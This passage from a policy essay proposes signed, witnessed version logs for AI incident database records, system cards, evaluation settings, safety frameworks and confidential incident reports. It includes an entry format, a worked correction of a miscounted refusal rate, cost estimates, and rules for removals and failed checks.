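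AIID needs a complete public history for each record more than it needs cryptography. It could make sure the site's existing history button shows every version back to the first, the effects of merges, and a short reason for each material change. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to keep "a recoverable change record" when they clean up old entries in bulk, so AIID could start by publishing those records.

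Signed snapshots would add some protection against tampering. The software could sign the database export each week and enter its hash in a log that another organisation runs. Weekly entries would miss an edit that someone made and reversed between exports, but the record's own history should show it.

The software should build each snapshot's hash from separate salted hashes of every version of every record. If it used a single hash of the whole export, nobody could check the rest of an old export once AIID had removed a victim's name from it.

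The best argument against all this is that AIID's editors have little time and its records have bigger gaps. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that independent databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. If AIID's editors have time for only one improvement to its record-keeping, they should choose the public histories, which its software can mostly produce automatically, and leave signed snapshots for later.

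### System cards and evaluation tables

A developer should log each system card before putting it online, so that no public version lacks an entry. The entry needs to include test conditions as well as the document's hash, because a test score means little without them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. But that score depended on OpenAI's *harness*, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% when the ARC Prize organisation tested it with its own harness.

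Both scores can be accurate. If a developer replaced one with the other and logged only the numbers, readers couldn't tell whether it had corrected an error or changed the test. The developer should therefore keep a settings file for each result, listing the exact model version, the harness, the version of the test, the number of questions and attempts, and the tools the model could use. The log entry would include a hash of that file.

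*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes machine-readable system cards that record a system's abilities under stated conditions, its hazards, and the fixes for those hazards across versions. Software could compare two of these cards row by row. The paper describes the card as a "living document", and because the card is meant to change, a version history is more necessary.

A rule that covered only system cards would have missed the Astra edits, which were to a launch post. Developers could solve this by keeping one logged evaluation table and using its figures in the card, the post and any later summary. A monitor could then flag any published figure that didn't match the table.

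Developers can reasonably object that publishing the settings of a good harness would help competitors. They could instead log a salted hash of the sensitive settings and show the settings themselves only to an auditor. Readers would have to rely on the auditor, but developers couldn't later change the settings to fit the score.

### Safety frameworks

The version history of a safety framework needs the full text of each old version and marked-up comparisons, so that readers can find dropped commitments that summaries omit. Cryptography would mainly help with small developers' frameworks, because few people have saved copies of them.

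Each version should also include the dates it took effect and stopped applying. An investigator can't always rely on the publication date, since a company might publish a new framework on March 1 that takes effect on April 1.

### Confidential reports to governments

Governments keep reports of serious AI incidents confidential, so these reports can't have a public version history. A company can instead publish a salted hash of the report, called a *sealed commitment*, and give the text and salt to an investigator later. If the investigator computes the same hash, nobody has changed the report since the company published the hash.

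The commitment should also cover the evidence behind the report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack the most sensitive parts, such as an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The paper recommends that developers retain this material for investigators. A developer that commits to the logs in the week of the incident can't secretly edit them a year later, though it could have edited them before committing.

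The date of a commitment can reveal that an incident has happened. If a company makes its first commitment in months on June 3, people will guess that something has gone wrong. Companies could instead publish one commitment every week, containing either that week's reports or random data. But outsiders then couldn't tell how many reports existed, and a company could later reveal only the ones that made it look good. The agency that receives the reports should therefore keep copies of the texts and salts and decide when to open the commitments.

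Sealed commitments suit mandatory reports better than voluntary ones. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few aim at both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to volunteer information that could lead to a fine. NASA runs American aviation's main voluntary reporting system for the regulator, and airline staff trust it partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. A permanent commitment that a prosecutor could open would weaken that trust.

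### What a log entry should contain

Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log. Monitors must be able to find every entry about a document, but an entry shouldn't contain anything that someone may later need to remove. The format below therefore uses only numbers, hashes and codes from fixed lists, and the document's text stays on the publisher's site.

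| Field | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher number | 4 | 17 |
| Document number | 8 | 52 |
| Version number | 4 | 3 |
| Log position of the previous version | 8 | 1,204 |
| Time of signing | 8 | June 12, 14:00 UTC |
| Type of change | 1 | Correction |
| Material or not | 1 | Material |
| Hash of the document | 32 | Computed from the salted hashes of its sentences |
| Hash of the model version | 32 | Identifies the exact model the developer tested |
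| Hash of the evaluation settings | 32 | Covers the harness, questions and scoring program |
| Hash of the reason for the change | 32 | Covers the published explanation |
| Publisher's signature | 64 | Covers all the fields above |

This comes to 226 bytes, less than the text of a short email. An incident database would leave the model and settings fields blank. The type of change is "first version" or one of the five kinds, from typo fix to removal.

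The publisher must save the text, the settings file and all the salts before it logs the entry. As Valsorda notes about the key directory, outsiders can't tell whether an operator has lost the original data or is hiding it.

### A corrected score from start to finish

In the earlier example, a developer's system card gave a refusal rate of 98% when the real figure was 96%. Suppose the model refused 480 of 500 dangerous requests, or 96%, and answered the other 20, but the scoring program counted each refusal twice. That would give 960 refusals out of 980, or 98%. The error matters more than the two-point difference suggests, because the model answered 4% of the dangerous requests, twice the 2% implied by the system card.

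The correction then goes through four stages:

1. Entry. The developer writes version 3 of the card, fixes the scoring program, and saves both with a written reason. It signs the entry in the table and sends it to the log, where it becomes the 1,311th entry.
2. Witness signatures. The log operator issues a checkpoint for the 1,311 entries. Each witness checks it, then adds the time and its signature, 72 bytes in all. In Valsorda's demonstration, this step took less than a second.
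3. Public notice. The developer puts version 3 online with the proof and a correction notice that includes the new count, 480 out of 500. It keeps version 2 at its own address and emails its business customers.
4. Later audit. Nine months later, an auditor gets the saved files and salts, recomputes the hashes and finds that they match the log. The auditor then runs the corrected program on the stored answers and gets 480 out of 500.

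Under *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means only that, at the stated time, the signed root hash belonged to the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. Witnesses don't vouch for the 96% figure or for any extra lines operators may add to a checkpoint. The correction notice therefore belongs with the document.

If the developer's safety framework required a refusal rate of at least 97% before release, the model passed only because of the scoring error. The log shows which figure the public saw and which framework was in force. The auditor's most important work is to find out what the hashes can't show, including when staff discovered the mistake and what they did about the model.

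### What it would cost

The estimate below covers AIID and one large developer. For AIID, it assumes the more expensive option of logging every change separately, not just weekly snapshots. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that AIID logged incident IDs 1153 to 1253 in three months, or about 400 a year. Globaia, which maintains its own collection of AI incidents, cites a similar 362 for 2025. The number of reports rose from more than 3,000 in September 2024 to over 5,000 in January 2026, or roughly 1,500 a year.

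If editors revise each new record three times, 400 incidents produce 1,600 versions. With 1,500 reports and an assumed 900 edits to older records, the total is 4,000 entries a year. If the developer publishes 40 documents a year and revises each four times, it produces 200 entries.

The hours, wages and fees are also assumptions. AIID's editors spend 10 minutes explaining each of 420 material changes and three hours on each of 40 removal requests. The developer's lawyers and researchers spend 15 hours on each of 40 material changes and 20 hours on each of five removals.

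| Yearly cost | AIID | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 4,000 (0.9 megabytes) | 200 (45 kilobytes) |
| Preparing routine entries | Automatic | 200 hours |
| Explaining material changes | 70 hours | 600 hours |
| Removal requests | 120 hours | 100 hours |
| Checking the log and fixing faults | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Staff cost | $14,280 at $60 an hour | $142,200 at $150 an hour |
| Hosting | $600 | $600 |
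| Witness fees | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $16,880 | $144,800 |
| Staff share of total | 85% | 98% |

Staff time makes up most of the cost in both cases, and the cryptography adds almost nothing. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in less than a tenth of a second, and AIID would take 25 years to produce that many entries. Even the full certificate log that Valsorda's organisation runs costs less each year than AIID's staff time in the table.

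Removal requests are the most uncertain item. If AIID received 200 a year instead of 40, handling them would take 600 hours and cost $36,000. Several public witnesses charge nothing, so witness fees could be zero, but their operators promise only best-effort service. The $2,000 is a guess at the price of a firmer commitment.

AIID's experience suggests that hosting could cost more than $600. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that in November 2025 the site transferred as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database, or almost two a minute. In December, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free, and hosting costs spiked. McGregor suspects that some visitors were AI agents.

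Suppose each new version of a record takes up 5 kilobytes. The 2,500 versions in a year would add 12.5 megabytes, and if visitors downloaded all of it 80,000 times a month, AIID would send out an extra 1,000 gigabytes each month. At 8 cents a gigabyte, that would cost $960 a year. With five years of accumulated versions, the cost would rise to $4,800 a year, about a third of the staff cost. AIID could reduce this by serving old versions as compressed files and letting regular users download only what had changed.

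An extra $17,000 a year is little for a company with $500 million in revenue but a serious expense for AIID, which McGregor says has run on a tight budget. AIID is seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services, and offers them "direct input into the development of the database". Some of these companies' customers may appear in AIID's records. Public version histories would let outsiders check whether records about those customers changed more often or more favourably than others.

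### Who should run and witness the log

A developer could run its own log, since witnesses would expose most tampering. The main advantage is that the company could publish corrections quickly, without anyone's approval. But it could also shut the log down or refuse to serve it. A shared log run by a university or nonprofit would be harder for one company to abandon, and AIID could use it without maintaining its own. Developers could pay most of the cost, as long as losing any one company's funding wouldn't force the log to close.

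A regulator has steadier funding and can compel companies to take part, but Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid collecting incident reports that might reflect badly on them. A regulator is the natural choice to run the version history for mandatory confidential reports, while an agency without enforcement powers suits voluntary ones. For public documents, the regulator could act as a witness rather than run the history.

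Rival companies make good witnesses because they have a strong motive to expose a false history and see only checkpoints, so they learn no secrets. A rival might withhold its signature out of spite, but this does no harm if the log can work without it. Auditors have the right skills but depend on developers for fees, and universities may depend on developers for grants.

A log could have seven witnesses: two universities, two audit firms, two AI developers and a library. If readers require five signatures, any two groups of five share at least three witnesses. The log could tolerate two dishonest witnesses without a split view, and it would keep working if two were offline.

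Witnesses should be counted by independent organisation, not by machine. Transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but acknowledges that one Google team is "the reputational unit" behind them all. The 15 should therefore count as one witness, and because Google also develops AI models, that witness is not independent for Google's own system cards.

A developer starting now would have to rely partly on test services or recruit its own witnesses. IPng Networks' production witness has no launch date, and Transparency.dev was still preparing the Google team's production witness. Capacity is less of a problem, since IPng has tested one of its witnesses with 50,000 logs, many more than AI documents would need.

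### Material changes and drafts

The publisher should make the initial decision about whether a change is material, because it knows what it meant to change. A company might label a weakened promise immaterial, but an auditor can test for this by checking a random sample of the changes labeled immaterial. If 10% of those labels were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one mistake about 96% of the time. Since the publisher logs every version, material or not, it can fix a wrong label by adding the missing explanation.

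A change to an incident record is material if it could alter a count or a citation. Material changes include those to the date, the alleged developer or deployer, the harm, the boundary of the incident, and whether it counts as an incident. Merging or removing records is also material.

Drafts should stay exempt until the public can open them. Companies have a fair argument for a grace period after that, since they often fix launch-day mistakes within hours. But a grace period could hide important changes. With a four-hour one, OpenAI could have treated Astra's original hallucination rate of 4.2% as a draft.

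A better rule is to log every public version immediately but allow one notice to explain all changes made in the first 24 hours. For AIID, the exemption should last until an editor accepts a submission. A company that sends a draft card to customers or officials who will rely on it should log that version too, with a salted hash if the text is still confidential.

### Who decides removals

The publisher should be able to take text down at once when it exposes a private person or helps an attacker, because speed matters most in those cases. For a victim's name, AIID's editors should also make the final decision. If they refuse to remove it, the victim should be able to appeal to someone outside the database. Fourteen days would be a reasonable limit for each decision.

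A developer shouldn't have the final say on removals from its own safety documents. Its security staff may well understand the danger better than any outsider, but they work for the company that the deleted text might embarrass. The developer should give a sealed copy of the deleted text to an independent reviewer, who has 30 days to approve the removal or order the developer to restore the text. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the text should stay down when the stated reason is security, because restoring dangerous instructions by default would be worse than a delay. The reviewer should publish the number of overdue cases.

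### What happens after a failed check

Automatic penalties are hard to evade, and nobody has to accuse a powerful company of lying. But a faulty disk can produce the same failed proof as fraud. The best compromise is an automatic label followed by a human investigation:

1. As soon as a check fails, software marks the affected document "unverified". Other documents keep their normal status.
2. The publisher and the log operator have seven days to explain the fault and provide the original file, its salts and any earlier checkpoints. Investigators compare these with the entry in a second log and with outside archives.
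3. If the original turns up and matches, the publisher restores the document and publishes the explanation. If only the log was faulty, the operator closes it to new entries and leaves it online as evidence.
4. If the publisher can't produce the original, the "unverified" label stays. Platforms and large customers can then refuse the developer's next model until an auditor has checked its other documents.
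5. If the evidence points to deliberate rewriting, the auditor refers the case to a regulator, who can decide whether the company made a false statement.

The last two steps would be too harsh for AIID, because it has no products to refuse and may simply have lost a backup. Researchers could leave the affected records out of their counts until the editors rebuild them from the original reports.
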